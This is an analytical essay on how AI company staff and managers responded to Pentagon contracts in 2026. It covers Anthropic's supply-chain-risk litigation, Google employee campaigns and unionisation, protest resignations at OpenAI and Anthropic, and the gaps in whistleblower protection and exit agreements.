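Anthropic was the first company to refuse the Pentagon in 2026, and its managers made the decision. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. By the company's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, then insisted in September on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

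The word "lawful" was central to the dispute. Turner told his colleagues that American law allows mass surveillance with AI because legislators didn't have AI in mind when they wrote it. He added that the Pentagon had killed more than 150 people in attacks off the coast of Venezuela and considered that legal too.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop its two limits. Anthropic refused, and that day President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated it a "supply chain risk" in early March. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this kind of designation (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round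 in its fight with the Pentagon*).

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that it did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she also found the supply chain risk designation to be "unlawful retaliation". Her permanent injunction against that designation stands, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

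The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the judges' concern that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

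The majority's view looks broad. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority still thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. On that reasoning, safety staff who train a model to refuse dangerous tasks could make their employer a security risk.

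Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

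Anthropic used its power to reject the terms of its own contract, but the Pentagon did not need its agreement to get AI for classified work. By early May, the Pentagon had signed with seven other companies.

### Staff at rival companies try to refuse together

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, it was also negotiating with Anthropic's competitors. Managers at Google and OpenAI could each reason that if their company refused, the other would take the work. Just before the February deadline, employees of both companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google had signed when The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style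 red lines on Pentagon surveillance* appeared, and the total later grew to about 1,000.

Whether such a letter can work depends on what the companies want. Suppose Google and OpenAI would each prefer to refuse if the other does. Each then needs only some assurance that the other will refuse, and evidence that the other's staff would resist a deal provides a little. But in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would rather sign whether or not its rival does, this assurance doesn't help. A rival's refusal may even make signing more attractive, because there is more work to win. Staff then need bargaining power over their own employer, and a letter alone gives them little of it.

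The signers also could not commit their managers to anything, or reach every possible supplier. Turner accepts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would have given the Pentagon its models anyway.

The common front did not last beyond the deadline, and Anthropic lost the support of its closest competitor within a day. Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff that he was working on a contract with the same limits Anthropic wanted, and that he hoped it would suit other companies too. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, the day the government moved against Anthropic. The company said the contract protected both red lines, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. If OpenAI was right, the Pentagon gave one company the same limits it was punishing another for wanting. The analysts' reading seems more plausible, because OpenAI was later among the companies that accepted "any lawful use".

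Staff also supported Anthropic in court. In March the nonprofit Protect Democracy organised a brief in which AI professionals at competing companies backed Anthropic's technical and policy concerns. Eighteen people at Google DeepMind signed, eight of them through Turner. The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini work.

On 18 March the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven after the 2018 protests. The new signatures on the brief added to their concern that Google might back out again, an effect the signers may not have expected. Belfield had correctly suggested that the 2018 protests might lastingly complicate relations between the military and technology companies. But the officials' doubts would not make Google want to refuse military work, and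 may even have encouraged it to accept looser terms to show that it was reliable.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner spent about three months trying to keep Google from signing, and his essay is the most detailed insider account of such a campaign. His efforts began over a different contract. In January 2026 federal agents killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition about this work. He thought that sit-ins, strikes and even the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers would also fail, but that ten people who were very hard to replace, or perhaps only one, might persuade the company.

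Turner was thinking of Dean, Google's thirtieth employee. In 2018, Dean and Hassabis had both signed a pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In a shorter version of the essay, published by Transformer, Turner writes that he wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed the contract.

Turner prepared for this carefully. After the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, he posted a message on an internal DeepMind channel that drew more than 125 heart reactions. He then privately approached the people who had reacted. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. Several senior employees also signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Turner did not want to depend on a large group, because Google could break it up by offering some members big bonuses to stay.

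Turner wrote a 25-page proposal in his spare time so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It proposed contract language and a review body, chosen by the chief scientist, that would advise on military contracts and could delay one by up to ten days. Google's cloud division would hold two of the body's seven seats. Google could overrule the body but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees. He says that experts in military and surveillance law read the proposal and thought well of it.

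Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body, and Turner does not disclose what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal despite the senior managers' assurances that it would not, and Turner learned of it from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m.

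Experts outside the company did not help much either. At a conference in Paris in February, Turner asked Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, to make a public statement. By Turner's account, Russell agreed, and his organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, promised to poll its members. The poll never took place and no statement appeared. The association's interim director gave several reasons, including that Anthropic had already said it would not give in. Many of these experts had signed general declarations against autonomous weapons, so they shared a policy aim in Haas's sense, but they did not act together against a particular contract.

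Turner's theory is untested because, as far as outsiders know, no one Google badly needed told Pichai before the signing that they would leave. Turner concludes that Dean made no such threat, because a threat would have won at least some binding limits. But this assumes the threat would have worked, which is the claim that needs testing. If Dean did threaten to leave and Google signed anyway, then even its most valued researcher had no veto.

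Dean left Google on 5 August, the day Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Turner praised Dean for honouring his pledge, but noted that nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon deal. Dean may have had other reasons to leave. Nolan (2026) interviewed employees for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, and they mentioned late models and the loss of prominent colleagues as well as a bruising fight over defence contracts (Fortune, 2026).

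### Google's contract and its reasons

On Monday 27 April more than 600 Google employees publicly asked Pichai to reject classified work, and the company signed a contract with the Pentagon hours later, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports. The contract allows the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Google's AI. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* describes wording against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Turner points out that these restrictions are worded only as what the Pentagon "should not" do, so they do not bind it. By signing, Google also gave up any right "to control or veto" what the government does with its models, so staff can no longer veto military uses through the company.

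IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that Google has publicly answered critics by saying it reviews government contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI principles. Hassabis gave staff a fuller defence, which is known mainly from Turner's critical account. He said Google's principles had not changed and that it still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. He also thought Google had to work with governments for democratic values to prevail. He preferred a seat at the table to an independent board, which he thought would probably fail in a crisis. Managers told staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", which normally means that a customer sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers.

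A company can reasonably decide to supply a democratic government, and a manager who stays involved may prevent something worse. Turner replies that Google could have offered the acceptable uses and refused the rest. He also doubts that API access protects anyone, because he expects the model to run on isolated government servers that Google cannot see. That is a guess, though classified networks do require such isolation. The claim that the principles had not changed is the weakest of these arguments, since the 2018 version listed things Google would not do and the 2025 version removed the ban on weapons.

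The review process sometimes stops a project. Turner mentions that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But reviewers could judge that contract because they knew what the customer wanted to build, whereas a contract that permits "any lawful use" requires them to approve uses that nobody has described to them.

### The DeepMind union

DeepMind's London staff responded by seeking a formal role through union recognition. Members of the Communication Workers Union there had voted in April, when reports suggested that a Pentagon deal was close, and 98 per cent backed seeking recognition. Fortune makes clear that only union members took part, though the result is often described as a vote of DeepMind's staff. One employee told The National that managers had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures and had answered questions at staff meetings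 with lines from the communications team.

The unions want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance. They also want the ethics body and the right to refuse projects. Google's offer of talks in May opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee to impose recognition, and they applied in November.

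On 1 December Steinhorn reported that staff would vote soon. If most voters say yes, the union will negotiate for about 1,200 people. The organisers hope more than half of them will vote. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, because a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces.

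Winning the ballot would not let the union veto military contracts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, which supports Google's narrow view of what staff may bargain over. The right to refuse a project is arguably a working condition, because it concerns what an employer can order a person to do, but the choice of customers is much harder to describe that way. Semafor expects the union to matter more as a source of bad publicity, and suggests it could also lead Google to invest less in Britain.

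### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Anthropic's case helps with the comparison, because it faced the same government in the same months as Google but made the opposite choice.

| | Google, 2018 | Anthropic, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to renew a contract | Whether to loosen an existing contract | Whether to sign a new classified contract |
| Opposition inside the company | About 3,000 staff signed a letter | Managers themselves objected | More than 600 staff signed a letter |
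| Other suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of government punishment | No comparable designation | Explicit threat, then designation | Visible from Anthropic's case |
| Written limits | None at first, then the AI Principles | Two limits in its contract | Ban on weapons and surveillance removed in 2025 |
| Result | Refused | Refused | Signed |

**Substitute suppliers** cannot explain the difference on their own, because the Pentagon had other suppliers in all three cases and two of the companies still refused. Substitutes do explain why refusals have not kept AI from the military. They may also have mattered more to Google in 2026, when the other suppliers were its direct rivals in selling general-purpose AI.

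**Government pressure** was much stronger in 2026. Turner warned Google's lawyers in March that if the threat to Anthropic stood, the government could use the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. He also thought Google's many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it left it exposed. But Google was reportedly close to a classified deal before the government designated Anthropic, so the designation can't have started the talks. A more general fear of the administration might have, since the Pentagon had told all its AI contractors in January to accept "any lawful use" within 180 days. Companies still had a choice, since Anthropic faced the most direct pressure and refused.

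The dismissals of 2024 probably made some people more careful, and may be one reason the April letter had a fifth as many signatures as the Maven letter. But hundreds still signed, and DeepMind staff began to organise after the dismissals. Signature counts don't show how many more people would have joined in if nobody had been dismissed.

**Weaker cohesion** would also reduce signatures, so the comparison cannot show whether it or fear caused the drop. There is some direct evidence of disagreement. Turner signed the April letter although he thought refusing all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts. Resignations were also few. In July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, though Liguori and Andreas Kirsch followed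 in October.

The altered principles made it easier to sign the contract, because staff could no longer argue that it broke a published promise. But the managers who signed it had also changed the principles, so the new wording may have been a cause of the decision or just an early sign of what they already wanted.

Managers' preferences look like the best explanation of why Anthropic and Google chose differently in 2026, since both companies faced the same customer and the same possible substitutes. This is far from proven, because the companies also differ in size, dependence on government and the agreements they had already signed. If this explanation is right, Belfield's third player was weaker than he thought. Staff prevailed in 2018, before managers had committed to military work, and failed after that.

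The work had also changed. Maven was a separate project, so employees could refuse to work on it. In 2026 the Pentagon bought access to Gemini, the same family of models that Google sells to everyone. Liguori worked on electricity grids and still felt that she was contributing to her employer's military business. Gemini's developers could withhold their labour from the Pentagon only if they stopped improving Google's main AI product, and managers have far more reason to resist that than to resist losing one contract.

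## Resigning in protest or staying to argue

Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori both tried to change Google from the inside before they resigned over its military work. Few of the colleagues who had signed petitions with them also resigned. Belfield borrowed the distinction between exit and voice from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book examined how people choose between leaving and speaking up when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse.

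One of Hirschman's starting points was the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though lorries competed with them. Hirschman thought competition had made things worse, because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries and stopped complaining. The state covered the railways' losses, so managers hardly missed the revenue from those customers.

Being able to leave gives employees who object more influence while they stay, as Belfield noted. But once they have left, managers hear less criticism, and the first to leave are often those who cared most. Threatening to resign can therefore achieve more than resigning, though managers will stop believing the threat if nobody ever leaves.

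In Hirschman's theory, loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives their objections time to work but can also keep them too long. An official who resigns over a bad war still lives in the country fighting it, unlike a customer, who can get away from a bad car by no longer buying it. The worse people in this position expect things to get, the more they feel they must stay to prevent the worst. Hirschman was thinking of American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War and kept their jobs. Their superiors came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and therefore discount. AI staff have the same difficulty, since an employee who expects a catastrophe won't escape it by resigning.

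### The case for staying

An employee who decides to stay usually reasons roughly as follows:

- The company will build its next model with or without me.
- If I leave, it will hire someone equally skilled who cares less about safety.
- While I am here, I can make the model safer or influence what managers decide.
- I could not do more good anywhere else.

If all of this is true, leaving makes things worse. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks this reasoning in detail and advises everyone against working at a frontier AI company.

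Most individual engineers could probably resign without holding up the company's work. A few researchers would delay a model by months if they left, but they are also the people managers listen to most if they stay.

Whether a departing employee's replacement would care less about safety depends on the job. After many safety researchers left in 2024, OpenAI hired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, so it could evidently still find people who care about safety to do safety work. A company hiring someone to make models more capable has much less reason to look for people who care about safety.

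The argument also holds only if an employee's work makes little difference to how powerful the models are but a real difference to how safe they are. Both can be true of someone on a safety team. For an engineer who makes models more capable, the benefit of staying has to come from something else, such as influence on colleagues. Some people who favour staying think this influence is large, because a company whose staff keep talking about the danger will take it more seriously than one whose worried staff have all left.

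Safety researchers at frontier companies can work with the most capable models and a lot of computing power. The forum writer credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark research, but objects that companies use safety work to improve their products. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, helped make chatbots marketable. Companies can also use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for making models more capable. The writer doesn't try to measure whether these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of safety research.

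Influencing managers is harder. An employee would have to reach a senior position, keep their own judgement, push the company against its financial interests and survive the backlash. The forum writer thinks safety-minded staff at OpenAI already tried this and lost. Wiblin is more hopeful about pressure from staff and outside critics. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he says it has achieved a lot for the modest effort involved, partly because companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and become harder to keep or recruit. Staff have this influence only while some of them might leave.

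Others stay so that they can raise the alarm in an emergency. The forum writer doubts that a new recruit could do this, because companies will probably restrict the most sensitive information to senior people. An employee may also get only one chance, since a company can move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work. This gives employees a reason to wait for very strong evidence, but by the time they have it, it may be too late.

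Whether someone could do more good elsewhere varies most from person to person. Organisations such as METR and Redwood Research employ people with similar skills, and governments need technical advice. The forum writer considers policy work more urgent and more neglected than safety research inside the companies.

### The case for leaving

The argument for resigning starts from the claim that frontier companies make the world more dangerous by speeding up AI. On this view, every employee contributes to the danger, including those who do safety work, and objecting inside the company doesn't change its direction. Leaving takes away some of the company's labour and frees the employee to warn others or work on something better.

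Many people at Anthropic would reject the first step, at least for their own company. Jacob Coxon described their thinking in his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish. He wrote that they understand the risks well but expect nobody else to behave responsibly, so they conclude that they have to build the technology first. He considers this an arrogant gamble that a private company should not take. This is again a disagreement about the prisoner's dilemma that Irving rejects, and about whether other companies would slow down or take the lead if Anthropic withdrew.

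Leaving one frontier company for another doesn't reduce the industry's workforce, but it can put pressure on the first employer, which loses staff to a competitor. Leaving the industry avoids helping a competitor, but if only the most worried people leave, development slows a little and the remaining staff are less worried on average.

Safety researchers also lend a company respectability, which they can withdraw by resigning. This may hurt the company less than it seems, because much ordinary training work consists of getting a model to do what its developers want. The company could present that work as its safety programme, and few legislators would notice the difference.

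Resignations have sometimes helped stop a project. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says one employee's resignation and public disclosure contributed to the end of Google's censored search engine for China. Google staff had also written a letter against the project, so it is hard to tell how much the resignation added.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much more capable than people. Both left in May 2024, and the company closed the team that week. The newsletter Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had left OpenAI within a few months, including two whom the company had reportedly dismissed.

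Leike had argued inside OpenAI before he resigned. He said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time" before he reached a breaking point. The company had promised his team 20 per cent of its computing power, but he said the team was sometimes short of computing power and found its research harder and harder to do. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He urged those who remained to act with the seriousness their work required.

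More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He said nobody had coordinated the departures and described them as people "individually giving up". He did not explain each departure, but he believed most of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for what it was building.

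Hirschman would have predicted something close to this, because the next time managers faced a choice between safety and speed, far fewer people were there to object. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had more influence over what was acceptable. But he had already left, so his account of the later months may rely on former colleagues.

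OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across the company. In a reply to Leike quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman promised to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They also said they were willing to delay a release if the model did not yet meet their safety standard.

Some of the people who left continued their safety work elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic to do what Fortune (2024) described as basically the same job, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also took a safety research role there. Sutskever started his own company to develop safe superintelligence. Fortune suggested that a company's safety record might become more important in the competition for talent. If so, employees who leave would put pressure on companies much as customers do when they switch suppliers.

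Dario Amodei and other safety-minded staff had set a precedent for this when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has a large safety programme, but it is also one more competitor in the race that worries Coxon. Nobody has a good way to weigh these two effects against each other, so it is hard to judge whether the exit reduced the danger.

No published study seems to compare a company's safety staff, computing power or research before and after a wave of departures. OpenAI continued to do safety research, and some of its staff signed the 2025 paper on readable reasoning. But this doesn't show whether safety teams received the resources Leike had asked for, or whether managers listened to them.

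### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, 27, specialized in pretraining rather than safety. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. He left the industry four months later.

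Jacob Coxon thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, and in an interview described in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. But he argued that the safety work is inadequate given the pressure the companies are under, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

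Coxon doesn't fit Hirschman's picture of the keenest critics leaving first. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and a friend had once tried and failed to talk him out of working on pretraining. But Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he had noticed when Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI. Those early exits may have influenced him, though he stayed for another two years and says his decision was mostly "a gradual emotional thing". Joe Benton's move to METR in late August was probably a bigger loss to Anthropic's safety team than Coxon's resignation.

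Coxon's resignation made his colleagues more willing to speak. One Anthropic employee wrote to others, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times that draws on a dozen employees of four companies. Some staff asked top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that companies needed to slow down.

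Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, wrote that Coxon was right. He thought the company was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo* reports that his colleague Samuel Marks said doubts tend to grow as people become more senior. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about the benefits and unprecedented risks of AI, and that it builds extensive safeguards into its models. Within days, Amodei and Altman both publicly supported slowing down.

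That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to strengthen safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that staff might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition is trying to solve the problem Kokotajlo described in 2024. When people give up and leave one at a time, each departure does the company little harm, but a group that might leave together can bargain before anyone goes.

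Two months later, many of those who had stayed were still worried. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* describes interviews in which staff at both companies raised alarms about unreleased models. Several feared that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were and would put profit first.

By then Coxon had doubts about leaving. At Stanford on 9 November he said he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. In the same conversation, quoted in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he said that companies only "give lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees" and prevent a mass exodus. If he is right, fear of losing staff has led executives to talk about slowing down but not yet to do it. But this is his interpretation of their motives, and he had left Anthropic before the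 public promises of September. On 19 November he told AFP that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down.

### What a resignation tells outsiders

People who see a resignation in the news have to decide how worried to be. If the employee gives up a lot of money, outsiders have more reason to believe the employee is sincere. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that people would seldom perform unless they believed what they were saying. Kokotajlo's decision to give up his OpenAI shares is an example.

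Coxon's case is more mixed. He resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Other researchers who quit over safety had typically done so after years in the job, once their shares were secure (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). But he kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money". After people mocked him for this, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). Even when he planned to keep the shares, he was publicly attacking a company whose success would make him richer.

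A sincere person can still be wrong, and a company with thousands of staff will employ some people who are much more worried than the evidence justifies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a company with 3,000 employees has a 20 per cent chance of doing very dangerous work and an 80 per cent chance of doing fairly safe work. Each year, one employee in 1,000 resigns in public alarm if the work is fairly safe, and two in 1,000 do if it is very dangerous. The outsider should therefore expect about three such resignations a year at a safe company and six at a dangerous one.

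Now the outsider hears that someone has resigned in alarm. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 95.0 per cent if the work is fairly safe and 99.8 per cent if it is very dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these two chances:

(0.20 ÷ 0.80) × (0.998 ÷ 0.950) ≈ 0.26

Odds of 0.26 to 1 are a probability of about 21 per cent, so the news has barely changed the probability. The number of resignations is much more informative.

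| What the outsider learns | Chance that the work is very dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| At least one person resigned in alarm this year | 21% |
| Exactly three did | 9% |
| Exactly six did | 44% |
| Exactly ten did | 93% |
| At least one person gave up a fortune to resign in alarm | 43% |

Three resignations should slightly reassure the outsider, because a fairly safe company would be expected to have that many. The last row assumes that one employee in 10,000 would give up a fortune by resigning if the work were fairly safe, and five in 10,000 if it were very dangerous. A single resignation is then considerable evidence of danger, because a fairly safe company would probably have none.

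These results depend on the assumption that employees decide independently, but they don't. They read the same internal messages and resign when their friends do, so ten resignations after a famous one are much weaker evidence than ten unconnected ones. Nobody knows the real resignation rates either. Newspapers report individual departures and seldom compare them with the size of the workforce or with earlier years.

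By this standard, the OpenAI departures of 2024 are strong evidence that something was wrong. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, about 14 of 30 people left. Even if a fifth of such a team left in a normal year, that would be only six people. But several of those who left went on to develop AI elsewhere, so their departures are better evidence about OpenAI's management than about the danger of AI in general.

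Coxon was one of several thousand people at Anthropic, so his resignation alone should change an outsider's mind very little. Hubinger's reply is better evidence because he leads the relevant research and had professional and probably financial reasons not to say that his employer has no plan. His estimate of the risk is still a personal judgement.

Outsiders can also hear from staff before they resign. After Coxon left, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews on frominside.ai with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes why some stayed and others left. Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high, but says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced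 the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of DeepMind advises viewers to distrust what she says because the company pays her.

Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon, and Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the series, has led Palisade. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that those who agreed mostly had something to say and that safety teams were over-represented. When SMARTmania wrote about the project, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. SMARTmania compares the interviews with a broader survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The 1,489 people who answered its question about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power gave a median probability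 of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent. Only about a tenth of those invited responded, so worried people may be over-represented there too.

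## Warning outsiders: secrecy agreements, whistleblower law and dismissals

Most of the people Palisade interviewed gave opinions about the risks of AI. An employee who wants a regulator to act usually has to supply facts as well, such as test results or warnings that managers ignored. Employment contracts normally require staff to keep such facts secret.

### What counts as whistleblowing

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a senior manager, a regulator, a legislator or, if they all fail, a journalist. People also call other employee actions whistleblowing, but the law treats those differently.

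- Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, whatever the motive. In September 2026 the news site The Information described a secret feature of OpenAI's Astra model, apparently from a leak. The source may have wanted to warn the public, help a competitor or please a reporter.
- Public dissent means criticising an employer openly without revealing its secrets. In October 2025 a small nonprofit accused OpenAI of intimidating it, and Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, publicly criticised his employer's conduct. Goldman (2025) covers the dispute in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.
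- Authorised work with outside assessors means sharing confidential information because the job requires it. Tomek Korbak did this when he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

A single conversation can fall into more than one of these categories. An employee who is authorised to speak to outsiders but mentions a fact outside the agreed scope has arguably leaked it, even if they meant to warn someone.

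### Dangers that break no law

Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report something illegal. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is typical. It protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation, even if reporting is part of their job.

An AI company can do something its staff consider dangerous without breaking any law. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hurried through safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model and launched it in May despite employees' concerns about the schedule. According to the article (summarised in Press Herald, 2024), this undermined a safety pledge the company had made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The pledge was voluntary, so an employee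 who reported the hurried tests to a regulator might have had no violation to cite, and therefore no protection.

American trade-secret law has a similar gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Dangers from AI are also harder to prove than most things whistleblowers report. An inspector can check whether a factory has locked its fire exits. A safety researcher may instead report that a model is becoming harder to monitor, and well-informed colleagues may disagree about how much this raises the risk of disaster. Laws usually protect an employee who turns out to be wrong if the belief was reasonable. Courts would have to decide what is reasonable in a field where experts' estimates of catastrophe run from 5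 to 70 per cent.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose a large part of their savings if they refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that month. The agreement even forbade former staff to mention that it existed. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity, and those who refused to sign risked losing units that had already vested (become theirs after they had worked there long enough).

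Unlike an ordinary duty of confidentiality, a non-disparagement agreement like this forbids even true criticism that reveals no secrets. Because the agreement itself was also secret, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed it. One of the first public signs of the arrangement was Daniel Kokotajlo's statement that he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

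Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Later in May, the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. OpenAI may never have used the clause, but its existence gave people who might lose most of their wealth a reason to keep quiet.

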